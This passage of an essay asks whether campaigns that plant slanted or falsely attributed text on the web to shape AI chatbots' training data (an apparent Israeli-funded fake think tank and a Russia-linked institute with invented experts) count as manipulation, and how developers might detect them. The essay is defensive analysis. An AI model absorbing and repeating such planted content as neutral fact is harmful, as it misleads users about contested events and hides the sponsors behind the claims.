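Margaret DeReus, who directs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian group, told 404 Media that Israel was funding "a disinformation and propaganda machine". Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) makes a more detailed case. The magazine ran 12 of the reports through a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. An analyst at NewsGuard called the site "a perfect mimicry" of an American think tank. Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained US foreign policy, but it also reports that some Hanover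 papers contradict the Israeli government. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities causes antisemitic incidents, and one Hanover paper calls the evidence for it weak.

The institute now admits on its funding page that an earlier version claimed it had no external funding, but insists that this was true at the time. That is hard to reconcile with one of the invoices, which is for $900,000 to develop the project and is dated 30 April. The institute may have written the earlier version before then or used "external" in a narrow sense; otherwise, the claim was false.

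Hanover, too, presents itself as checking other people's claims. Its researchers assessed popular videos about the war for *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026). According to Responsible Statecraft, they found contested claims in 19 of the videos, mostly on the Palestinian side.

### Four ways to define manipulation

Most people would agree that advocates may argue for a cause, even if they are paid, as long as the audience can judge the argument and its source. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation more precisely, and whether the two campaigns count as manipulative depends on the definition.

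*Online Manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. This separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly appeals to a person's reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes a person's acceptable options.

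Someone who visits a Clock Tower X site can scroll down and find out who paid, so on this definition the sites are probably not manipulative towards that visitor. That reasoning would not cover a radio listener who heard the same messages on Salem without being told their origin. Hanover is harder to judge because, although its label is just as easy to find, the rest of the page gives readers little reason to look for one.

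The definition leaves out manipulation that the target can see. A man tells his sister that if she loved him, she would lend him the money. She knows exactly what he is doing but gives in because she feels guilty. Most people would say he manipulated her.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. For example, people should believe what the evidence supports and fear what is dangerous. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous when the facts don't justify it. The relevant standards are the ones the influencer himself accepts, so someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith isn't manipulating anyone, because he is trying to improve the listener's beliefs.

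Whether the campaign is manipulative then depends on what Parscale and Hanover's writers believe. If Parscale believes that his articles give readers a truer picture, they are not manipulative, even where they are wrong. Outsiders can't know what he believes, but a text can contain clues. The Guardian found that Hanover's reports cite one 2022 study 454 times. The study is about antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of European news outlets, but reports on land registration and the 1948 expulsions cite it too. It is hard to believe that the writers thought it so relevant to land registration. More likely, they wanted readers to associate criticism of Israel with antisemitism wherever they encountered it. They may also have used a template.

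Noggle judges influencers by their own standards, which is too lenient in some cases. A preacher might sincerely think that everyone should live in constant terror of hell, and use every theatrical trick he knows to terrify his congregation. He still seems to be manipulating them, even though he is giving them the emotion he thinks they should have.

**Bypassing reason.** Cass Sunstein (2016), in *The Ethics of Influence*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is the textbook case. By this definition, neither campaign looks very manipulative, at least toward its human readers. Hanover's reports are long and cite many sources, and most people would need patience and some reflection to finish one. The Clock Tower X sites also mostly publish articles that make arguments, although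 Compassion Pulse, which tells stories about the human cost of what Israel's enemies do, appeals more to emotion.

Yet an ordinary lie works through the victim's reason instead of bypassing it. The liar supplies a false premise, and the better the victim reasons from it, the more reliably he reaches the liar's conclusion. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a more troubling example in which nobody lies. A man wants an acquaintance dead and knows that the acquaintance would kill himself if he stopped believing in God. The man gives him good arguments for atheism, the acquaintance reasons through them soundly, and the plan works.

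Two accounts of propaganda fit a developer's problem better than definitions based on an exchange between two people, because they deal with public messages. Sheryl Tuttle Ross's *Understanding Propaganda* (2002) defines propaganda as an epistemically defective message used to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. A defective message may be false, or it may connect true claims in a misleading way.

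Both campaigns meet the conditions about politics and persuasion, so whether they are propaganda depends on whether their texts are defective. Someone has to check that article by article. Hanover links almost any subject to antisemitism, and those connections look misleading. Drop Site describes a Clock Tower X article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. If the evidence doesn't support that claim, the article is defective too.

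Ross's definition misses covert campaigns whose content is good. From 1953 the CIA secretly helped fund *Encounter*, a London magazine that published some of the best essayists of the period. Its editors and contributors could honestly say they wrote what they thought, and many knew nothing about the money. The essays were often excellent, so by this definition they weren't propaganda, but readers who learned about the funding in 1967 still had reason to feel used.

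In *How Propaganda Works*, Jason Stanley (2015) focuses more on the ideal a message claims to serve than on the message itself. The kind of propaganda he considers most dangerous to democracy, "undermining" propaganda, is presented as embodying an ideal but tends to erode it. For example, a tobacco company might set up a research institute to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The institute uses the authority of science to make science less useful to the public. Under Stanley's definition, the content can be true and the speaker sincere.

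On this account, the charge of manipulation is strongest against Hanover, which says that its reports "take no policy positions" and show only what the evidence shows. If it selects evidence for a paying government, it uses up the trust that honest think tanks depend on. The same goes for Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction, which rely on the authority of fact-checking. Paxpoint and Truth About Iran don't claim to be neutral, so the charge against them is weaker.

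But Stanley's definition can also apply to honest people. Suppose a sincere but careless fact-checker publishes a string of mistakes and makes the public trust fact-checking less. He presented his work as an example of accuracy but it eroded accuracy, so the definition, read literally, makes him a propagandist, even though most people would just call him bad at his job.

### True statements, carefully chosen

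Hanover's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) is a useful test because it isn't crude. It opens by stating that no court has reached a verdict on war crimes in Gaza. It explains that the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant required only the lowest of the court's three standards of proof. It reports that a UN commission, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International all found that Israel had committed war crimes. It gives Israel's figures for food entering Gaza, but warns that they come from a party to the war and that nobody weighed the cargo at the crossings.

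A reader could learn a good deal from this, but the slant is in what the writers emphasize. They repeatedly mention the lack of a verdict, though they also explain that the court can't hold a trial while the suspects stay away, so the missing verdict is weak evidence about what happened in Gaza. The report ends with a section on antisemitic Facebook comments from 2021, more than two years before the war began. In another Hanover report, which 404 Media quotes, the writers describe six documents alleging a policy of starvation as "a count of assertions".

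Selecting evidence can greatly change what readers conclude, even if every sentence is true. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence on a question, four for one answer and six against it, and each should double or halve the odds. A reader who started at even odds and saw all ten would reach odds of 4 to 1 against. If the same reader saw only the four favourable pieces and one of the others, they would reach 8 to 1 in favour.

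Defence lawyers select evidence that helps their clients, and people don't call it manipulation because the jury knows this is a defence lawyer's job and takes it into account. When selective text gives readers a false belief, it is often the belief that they are seeing a fair sample. On Noggle's account, creating that belief is enough for trickery if the writer intends it, and on Ross's account, the misleading connection makes the message defective even though each part is true.

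So the same article could be advocacy under one title and manipulation under another. "The Israeli Government's Case on the War Crimes Allegations" would be a fair title for much of what Hanover published. The writers seem to understand how much a source's role matters, because their bibliography labels NGO Monitor and the American Jewish Committee as advocacy organisations, and Israeli figures as a party's self-reporting. But they describe their own institute as a producer of data-driven research and name its sponsor only in small print at the foot of the page.

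The papers that contradict Netanyahu may show that Hanover's writers had some independence. But a clever advocate would also concede minor points to gain credibility, and we can't tell which it was from the text alone. Paid campaigns select their evidence, but so do human rights groups, newspapers and the Quincy Institute when they choose what to write about. A developer who treated every selection as manipulation would have very little left to train on.

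### People who believe a planted claim

In 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet backing, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had created AIDS as a weapon. Soviet intelligence had planted the letter, and later in the decade it spread the story around the world (Thomas Boghardt, *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, 2009). Many people who passed the claim on believed it. Some had an understandable reason for distrust, since US health officials had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study.

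The Soviet officers who planted the letter were manipulating people under all of these accounts except perhaps the bypassing one, which doesn't explain lies well in general. The people who believed the story are harder to classify. An activist who repeated it at a public meeting hid nothing and meant to inform people, so she wasn't a manipulator under Susser and co-authors' definition or Noggle's. Her speech could still be propaganda under Ross's definition, since she was trying to persuade a large group for a political cause and her message was false.

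The disagreement comes from asking different questions. Noggle asks whether a person has done something wrong, which depends heavily on what she believed. A developer has to decide how much weight to give a page, and its text may be identical whoever posted it. The activist's sincerity also doesn't make the claim less harmful in a training set. This situation is common. Some of the people who reposted the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues traced may have believed it.

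A developer could avoid judging the activist by asking how much evidence her page adds. If a hundred people repeat the *Patriot* letter without checking it, their pages amount to one piece of weak evidence. The developer would then have a reason to count them as fewer than a hundred independent reports, without accusing anyone of bad faith. But the developer would need to know where the claim started, which in this case took years and the testimony of former intelligence officers to establish.

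### When the first reader is a machine

The definitions all describe someone influencing another person directly. Text written for models reaches people through a model. Piro's writers want a model to treat their report as credible, and the person whose opinion may change is someone who later asks a chatbot about Gaza and never visits the Hanover site.

A campaigner can manipulate people through a model even if the model itself can't be manipulated, which may not be possible because it may have no beliefs to corrupt or autonomy to violate. Similarly, a press officer who deceives an honest editor to reach a newspaper's readers has manipulated those readers, whether or not the editor was manipulated too. Readers also treat the features that Market Brew found effective, such as a factual tone and good organisation, as signs of reliability. Using these features on purpose is ordinary good writing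 if the content deserves the trust, but otherwise it fakes reliability.

Training also separates claims from their source. A chatbot that searches the web can link to what it found. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who has reported on the Hanover site, told the Guardian that he worries more about training, because a model that repeats what it has learned "won't even cite the sources". Extraction often removes a label at the foot of a page, and even if the label survives, pretraining blends the page with billions of others. Influence that was open on the website is then hidden from the user, which is what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum warn about.

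This definition of manipulation requires the manipulator to conceal the influence intentionally, but here the developer's software removes the label. Training also removes the source of everything else, including encyclopedias and vaccine schedules. If losing the source were enough to count as manipulation, every pretrained model would be constantly manipulating its users.

Other people write openly for models too. The economist Tyler Cowen said in a 2025 interview that he had written his latest book mostly for AIs. The same year, the blogger Scott Alexander announced a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook to produce about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI turns out well, in the hope that future models would learn better behavior from them. Methods for drawing models to a site are also common. Hanover's site had an llms.txt file, which describes a site's contents for AI systems, but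 Common Crawl found 584,107 such files in its July 2026 crawl.

Writing for machines, writing with machines and writing a lot are poor signs of manipulation by themselves. Silverbook's project shares these features with Hanover's. He planned to use AI to produce text in bulk for machines, not people, in order to change what chatbots do, and the chatbots' users would never know. But the novels are fiction, their purpose is public, and nobody would mistake them for the findings of an independent institute. Cowen puts his name on his book. Charities that want models to give good answers about the diseases or animals they work on can therefore use these methods without necessarily being manipulative.

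One difference may be whether the campaign depends on its source being lost. Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulators choose a method because it works, without much caring whether it helps the other person see why they should agree. A contract that pays for "sentiment movement" encourages that attitude but doesn't prove it, since health ministries also judge their campaigns by how many people get vaccinated. A better clue is whether a publisher keeps the source visible when doing so would be easy. Clock Tower X could put "The Israeli government argues that" in the first sentence of every article, where text extraction would probably keep it. It would have little reason to leave those words out if it expected the articles to persuade people just as well with them.

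Adding the words wouldn't guarantee that a model would repeat them, and FARA may not require them. Publishers may also leave them out of habit, because they have always put legal notices at the bottom. But a charity that signs its name in the text has done what it can for the later reader, which is more than a campaigner does by leaving the name where machines will drop it.

### Why "we correct falsehoods" is no defence

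All of these philosophers allow that a manipulator can use accurate statements, as Gorin's murderous atheist does. An honest person can also spread a false statement, though Ross and Stanley would still sometimes call the result propaganda. All the definitions distinguish influence that works because the audience can see good reasons for a claim from influence that works because something keeps them from judging it properly. The philosophers disagree about whether that something is a hidden influence, a faulty state of mind, a failure to deliberate, a defective message or a false claim to serve an ideal. Most also require an intention to influence people, but every advocate has that intention.

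A campaign can be right that the other side is spreading misinformation and still manipulate its own readers. Iran's government does spread falsehoods, so some of what Parscale's sites rebut may well deserve rebuttal. That would count in favour of those articles, but Fact Signal could still be misleading its readers about what kind of site it is. The CIA deceived *Encounter*'s readers even though the magazine's essays about Soviet repression were often right.

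A campaign's claim to be correcting misinformation is also nearly useless as evidence of honesty. Honest and dishonest fact-checkers will both say that they correct falsehoods, because it is an easy claim to make. If both are equally likely to say it, hearing it should not change our estimate of their honesty. Checking the corrections would tell us more, but mainly about whether the claims are accurate, which is what the content-based tests are for.

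On these accounts, the case for calling Hanover manipulative is fairly strong, and much of it rests on a government's paid publicist appearing to be a neutral institute. The case against the two fact-checking sites is similar but weaker, because less is known about how they choose and check their claims. Paxpoint looks more like ordinary advocacy with an unusual audience. A developer can compare who appears to be speaking with who is paying, even though it can't observe Parscale's intentions or a reader's state of mind.

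## Do hidden identity and hidden payment mark out manipulation?

Comparing the apparent speaker with the real one covers four situations. The writer may be anonymous or use a false identity, and a sponsor's payment for the text may be undisclosed or disclosed to readers, perhaps only in small print. These situations can overlap, as in Hanover's unsigned but labelled reports, which combine anonymity with disclosed payment.

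| Situation | What a developer could check | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity | Missing bylines, address or staff list | Why the writer withheld the name |
| False identity | Whether the named authors exist, hold the posts claimed and agree that they wrote the text | Who really wrote it |
| Undisclosed payment | Leaked invoices, court records, accounts that a site shares with a known contractor | Most payments, and whether the payer controlled the text |
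| Disclosed payment | Labels on the page, public registers, annual reports | Sponsors who should have registered but didn't |

Until 2018, anyone could look up the name and address behind most web domains. Registrars then began hiding private owners' details to comply with EU data protection law, so a hidden registration now reveals almost nothing about a site. Shared hosting is also weak evidence that sites have the same owner, since one server can hold thousands of unrelated sites. A shared advertising or analytics account is stronger evidence, because someone had to put the same account number on each site, though a web designer with many clients might do that innocently.

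False identity is the easiest of the four to prove, because real people can contradict false statements about themselves.

### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. The institute's main product is an index that it claims measures the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries. According to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), Russia ranks fourth, after the United States, China and Switzerland.

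The institute listed hundreds of experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Neither has commented, but several others on the list say they had nothing to do with the institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three of the council's current and former experts were listed and had never heard of the institute. Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned of his listing from a journalist. UNICEF denied being a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that two of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded.

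OpenAI also checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies from elsewhere. Three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute had written one of the copied articles, about migration governance, but the site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. After OpenAI published this, the site changed the byline to Kate Hooper, one of the real authors. The names are so similar that someone may have confused the two women.

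The institute rejects the accusations. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, it says it publishes original research and keeps an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". Keeping a library might explain why the institute hosted papers by people it had never contacted, but not why it listed those people as its experts or UNICEF as its partner.

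Most of the evidence for the Russian link was visible only to OpenAI. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove signs that a Russian had written the posts. OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to a handful of people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. Another developer wouldn't need to work out that connection, because it could confirm that the affiliations were false by writing to the professors. But nobody can do this for every site in a web crawl, so it is practical only for sites under suspicion.

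The copied articles also show that a test of identity can give a different result from a test of accuracy. Most of them were real scholarship and would probably have passed a check for accuracy. A developer also has to remove them carefully, because if deduplication has kept the institute's copy of an article and deleted the original, blocking the institute removes the honest scholar's work altogether.

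Blocking the domain wouldn't catch everything either. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the operators planted papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a paper presenting the Burke index, appeared on a political science preprint server in May, three months before the exposure. Neither OpenAI nor Meta names it as one of the planted papers, and its authors may be scholars who took the index seriously. The server is respectable, so knowing where the paper was hosted wouldn't help a developer judge it.

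Apparent connections between sites can also mislead investigators. In 2024, OpenAI judged the reach of another influence operation partly by its "information partnerships" with British websites. Later research suggested that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the administrators' knowledge. If so, a developer that treated the sites as willing partners would have wrongly penalized them.

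### Why readers need to know the source

People can judge a report better if they know who produced it. Suppose an independent institute has an 80% chance of publishing a report that clears a government of some charge if the government is innocent, and a 20% chance if it is guilty. Seeing the report should then multiply a reader's odds of innocence by four, so a reader who started at 50% confidence in the government's innocence should move to 80%. The government's own publicist would publish such a report in either case, so seeing it should leave the reader at 50%. A reader who mistakes the publicist for the institute ends up far too confident, even if nothing in the report is false.

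Under American broadcasting rules dating from 1944, stations had to disclose the "true identity" of whoever supplied or paid for a programme, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. If an agent had arranged the broadcast, the station had to name the client instead of the agent. Otherwise, a sponsor could have stayed hidden by hiring a company that nobody had heard of.

The test is also attractive because it is neutral. Meta removes networks from Facebook and Instagram for using false identities and coordinating, whatever they post. Its report covers several Russian networks, but also one run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that invented journalists to argue for supporting Ukraine's military. Meta says it also filters known influence operations out of training data.

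### Publius and Mrs McIntyre

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax to people attending a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax reported her, and the state elections commission fined her $100 for distributing unsigned campaign literature. In 1995, after her death, seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that the Ohio law violated the First Amendment.

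Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave several honest reasons for leaving out a name. A writer may fear retaliation or social ostracism, or just want privacy. An unpopular writer may want readers to judge the argument without being influenced by their dislike of its author, much as law professors grade exams without seeing the students' names. Stevens also argued that if readers don't know the author, her name and address add little.

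The famous precedent is the *Federalist Papers*, essays signed "Publius" in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Their opponents used names like "Brutus" and "Cato", so a developer who downweighted text by unnamed authors would have penalised both sides. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in McIntyre's case because he believed the founders had understood freedom of the press to cover anonymous political writing. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, pointing out that every state except California had some form of the law the Court was striking down.

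Publius did hide the relevant fact that Hamilton and Madison had both signed the Constitution they were recommending. In the first essay Hamilton wrote that his motives "must remain in the depository of my own breast", but that everyone could judge his arguments. Hanover defends its missing bylines in nearly the same way. The defence works better for Publius, because most of the *Federalist* is reasoning about how a government would behave, which readers can follow and dispute, whereas readers of a long survey of evidence have to trust whoever selected it.

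The First Amendment restricts governments, not private developers, but Stevens's reasons are still good ones for anyone choosing training data to ignore anonymity. They don't extend to false identity. Ohio had a separate law against falsely identifying the source of a campaign statement, and the Court cited it as a more direct way of dealing with fraud, without ruling on whether it was valid.

Even so, a crude test for false identity could have caught McIntyre. She signed as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which sounds like a group, but she acted alone apart from some help from her son and a friend. Publius was three men writing as one. Neither pretence gave readers much reason to believe something they would otherwise have doubted. A false name matters more when it suggests expertise, independence or first-hand knowledge that the author doesn't have, as the professors' names did for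 the Burke Institute.

### Dissidents and whistleblowers

To avoid arrest, a dissident may have to go beyond anonymity and invent a name, a job and a home town, which from outside can look just like an influence campaign. In 2011 many readers followed *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog supposedly written by a young woman called Amina Arraf. When a post reported that armed men had seized her, people campaigned for her release. The author turned out to be Tom MacMaster, an American student in Edinburgh, who had illustrated her life with photographs of a woman in London. Syrian activists complained that he had put them in danger and made them harder to believe.

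A developer reading that blog in May 2011 could not have distinguished MacMaster from a real woman in Damascus who had changed her name to stay alive. The sensible response is to require evidence that an identity is false in a way that matters, and not to count a missing address or an untraceable name as such evidence. A developer who follows this rule will miss similar hoaxes until someone exposes them, but the alternative is to downweight nearly everyone who writes from a dictatorship.

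Whistleblowers can often go to a newspaper instead, whose editors check who they are and vouch for them without printing their names. That protects the source and still gives readers an accountable publisher, but it only helps people who can reach a newspaper that is free and willing to publish their story.

### Paid staff and Wikipedia's rule

People with an interest in the subject pay for most professional writing. Charities pay staff to write about the diseases they fight, and companies pay engineers to write the manuals for their products. Readers usually expect this, so payment alone can't be the test for manipulation. A rule against undisclosed payment would also cover much more than influence campaigns, though it seems more reasonable. Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute found in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) that 18 of the 50 leading American foreign policy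 think tanks revealed nothing about their donors. Some of those donors may have wanted a particular conclusion, but others may just have wanted to avoid further requests for money.

Wikipedia has a more precise rule. Since 2014 its terms of use have required anyone paid to edit to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. Editors can still use pseudonyms, so a reader may learn that a drug company paid for an edit without learning who made it. The English-language edition also strongly discourages paid editors from directly changing the articles they are paid to work on, and asks them to propose changes for others to review. Museum staff and professors who edit in good faith don't have to make these disclosures unless their employer pays them specifically to edit.

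Wikipedia's disclosure rule separates the writer's name, which readers can often do without, from the sponsor's, which they usually need. It also sensibly depends on whether someone paid for the particular text, not on whether its author has a job. A developer could borrow both ideas, but enforcing them is harder. In 2015 Wikipedia's volunteers blocked 381 accounts from a single undisclosed paid-editing ring after examining editing records and technical data about the accounts. A developer with a web archive has neither the records nor the technical data, and a publisher who never agreed to Wikipedia's terms breaks no promise by failing to disclose payment.

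### Labels that few people notice

A sponsor can comply with the law and still leave most readers unaware of who paid. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement looks like an article, but readers often miss the label. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page with a sponsored article, and only 17 (7%) recognised it as advertising. People might be more alert when reading about a war than when reading a commercial article like this one, but the figure is low enough to doubt that a line at the foot of a page informs many readers.

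A developer doesn't have the same problem, because its software can look for a label every time, if it does so before text extraction. The software can also check whether the sponsor's name appears in the article itself.

How the developer should treat a labeled text is less obvious. The label shows that a sponsor has an interest, which seems a reason to give the text less weight, but the 1987 U.S. Supreme Court case *Meese v. Keene* gives a reason not to. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, one of which had won an Oscar. FARA then classed such material as "political propaganda", and Keene argued that the term would damage his reputation. He cited a poll in which 49.1% of people said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who showed films with that classification.

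The Court upheld the law. Stevens, again writing for the majority, pointed out that the legal definition included material that was "completely accurate". He added that the law let anyone show the films and only gave audiences more information, and that Keene could add his own explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas* reports that the three dissenters replied that in practice the labels "taint the message". Congress seems to have partly agreed, because in 1995 it replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials".

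If a developer downweights text because it has a FARA label, Stevens's defence no longer works. The label would then reduce how far the message travels, and the sponsor would have no audience to explain itself to. Downweighting labelled text would also reward hiding. Let d be the weight a developer gives to openly sponsored text, and p the chance that it catches a sponsor who hides. If the developer gives a weight of 0 to text from hidden sponsors it catches and 1 to text from those it misses, hidden text gets an average weight of 1 − p. A sponsor who cares only about reaching the model does better by hiding whenever 1 − p is greater than d. With d at 0.1, the developer would have to catch more than 90% of hidden sponsors to make openness the better choice. With d at 1, hiding is never better. FARA's criminal penalties give some sponsors another reason not to hide, but they don't apply to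 a domestic oil company or a party donor.

Who appears on a register also depends on the government that keeps it. Russia has its own "foreign agent" law, which the authorities have used to label independent news outlets, including Meduza. A developer who downweighted everyone registered as a foreign agent in any country would help the Kremlin suppress its critics.

### Twitter's label on NPR

On 4 April 2023 Twitter labelled the account of NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media". It had used similar labels for outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. Twitter's policy defined state-affiliated media as outlets whose editorial content a state controls, for example through money or political pressure. The policy had named NPR and the BBC as examples of publicly financed outlets that did not qualify, because they had editorial independence, but Twitter deleted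 the reference to NPR around the time it added the label.

NPR said that it received less than 1% of its annual budget directly from the federal government. The full share was higher, because NPR also got money from local stations, which received federal grants too, but nobody produced evidence that officials controlled its reporting. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, told an NPR reporter that the label was meant to treat American and foreign outlets equally but might not be accurate. Within days Twitter changed it to "government-funded media". NPR stopped posting on Twitter on 12 April, and about nine days later Twitter removed such labels from all outlets, including RT and Xinhua.

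Twitter's written test was fairly good, but Twitter erred by judging funding instead of control. Funding is easier to observe but is a poor substitute, because the BBC, a university and a state propaganda agency may all depend on public money. Looking only at funding can also miss a privately owned newspaper that a government controls by threatening its owner. A developer using the same shortcut would make the same mistakes, and they would be harder to notice because a publisher can't see its weight in a training set, whereas NPR could see its label and complain within hours.

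Withdrawing the labels after the mistake about NPR also helped the outlets that had been labelled accurately. NewsGuard found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media accounts in English rose by 70% over the following 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how far it recommended those accounts, so the missing labels can't account for the whole increase.

### A narrower test, and who would still suffer

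In the most defensible version of the test, a developer would downweight a text if outsiders could verify that its publisher had misstated who was behind it or hidden a sponsor who commissioned or controlled it. Knowing the truth would also have to give a reasonable reader less reason to believe the text. Anonymity alone wouldn't count, and neither would payment that the publisher had clearly disclosed.

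The Burke Institute clearly fails this test. The Clock Tower X sites mostly pass, and Hanover remains a hard case. Two people could apply the test honestly and still disagree about whether Hanover's label is sufficient, though they would be disagreeing about presentation rather than about Gaza.

Such a rule would still count against some innocent people. A Syrian exile who pretends to be writing from Damascus misstates something readers care about, even if she does it to protect her family there. A human rights group in Belarus may have to hide a foreign donor, because revealing the grant could send its staff to prison. A developer could make exceptions for people in danger, but it would have to find out who they were, and a list of their names would put them at risk.

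Other burdens depend on who investigates. Meta has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began publishing its findings. Those numbers reflect both how many campaigns each country runs and where Meta and its partners look. A government with enough power over its own press may not need false names, since ordinary newspapers will print its scripts under their own names. Waight and colleagues traced only 12% of the matching Chinese documents to known government or news domains, and the people who posted the rest may have hidden nothing about themselves. This test would therefore reduce the weight given to text from a small group that invents a few journalists, but could have almost no effect on a state that scripts real ones.

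## Does coordination separate a campaign from a movement?

A government that scripts real newspapers may leave every byline accurate, but it can't easily hide that the papers print the same words. A developer who checks whether outlets are coordinating could therefore catch some campaigns that checking the authors' identities would miss. However, people who sincerely agree also coordinate, and political movements do it on purpose.

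### Facebook's definition

Facebook made this kind of test famous. In December 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, described "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as cooperation between several pages or people to deceive others about their identity or their activities. Many of the Internet Research Agency's posts before the 2016 US election were not false and did not break Facebook's content rules. The company could remove such accounts for their behaviour without ruling on what they posted.

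Gleicher's definition is very broad if read literally. In June 2020 TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music urged one another to request free tickets to Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay at home. Brad Parscale, who was running the campaign at the time and later worked for Israel, boasted of more than a million requests. The fire department counted about 6,200 people in an arena with 19,000 seats. Parscale denied that the prank had kept anyone away, and he may have been right, since a ticket didn't reserve a seat. But the prank still fits the definition, because the people behind it worked together to mislead the campaign about what they were doing.

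The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in Slate soon afterwards that nobody can define coordination or inauthenticity without making value judgements. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* reproduces a passage in which she calls both "matters of degree" and predicts that all kinds of people will exploit the ambiguity. This is a strong objection to a rule that either removes an account or leaves it alone. It is a weaker objection to a developer's choice of training text, because the developer can give a text less weight the more coordinated or inauthentic it seems, though someone still has to decide how quickly the weight should fall.

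Facebook had already begun to narrow the term. After a policy update in October 2019, it covered only groups that relied on fake accounts, and in later reports the company says that fake accounts must be central to the operation. The TikTok users would not meet this definition, because most of them had used their own accounts.

The definition also misses people whom many would want to catch. In September 2020 the Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative group, was paying teenagers in Arizona to post messages that cast doubt on postal voting and played down the coronavirus. The posts often used identical words and didn't mention the payment. The group replied that this was sincere activism by real people, which may have been true of many of them. The next month Facebook removed 200 accounts and 55 pages and banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm running the effort,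 for using fake accounts. It did not ban Turning Point. A teenager paid to post the same script under her own name fell outside the definition, though her readers had the same reason to feel misled.

In September 2021 Facebook added a separate policy for real people who cause harm together, and first used it against a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement opposed to pandemic restrictions. The members had not faked their identities, so Facebook went back to judging content and justified the removal by what they had posted, including health misinformation and incitement to violence.

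### How detection works

Most detection methods follow roughly the steps that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. An investigator first picks a trace that independent people would rarely share, such as the same obscure links or the same hashtags in the same order. Software then scores the similarity of every pair of accounts, usually giving rare items more weight than popular ones. These scores make a network in which accounts are points and similarities are connections. Most of the connections are weak, so the investigator deletes any that chance could explain and looks for clusters of accounts that are still tightly joined. Somebody then has to read the posts and decide what each cluster is.

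Websites under common control may publish near-identical text, go online or post at the same time, share a server or an advertising account, or cite one another far more than other sites cite them. A developer can measure text overlap and links from a crawl. Timing is harder to measure because a crawler records when it fetched a page, not when someone published it. Domain registration dates come from separate public records.

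Text overlap is the easiest trace to work through by hand. Suppose three sites each publish one sentence about an invented candidate:

- Site A: Jane Doe is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing.
- Site B: Jane Doe is the stronger choice for voters who care about taxes.
- Site C: Voters who care about housing should read both candidates' plans before deciding.

Each sentence has twelve words, and so ten runs of three consecutive words. A common score, Jaccard similarity, is the number of runs two texts share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined:

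J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B share 9 of 11 runs (0.82), A and C share 3 of 17 (0.18), and B and C share 2 of 18 (0.11).

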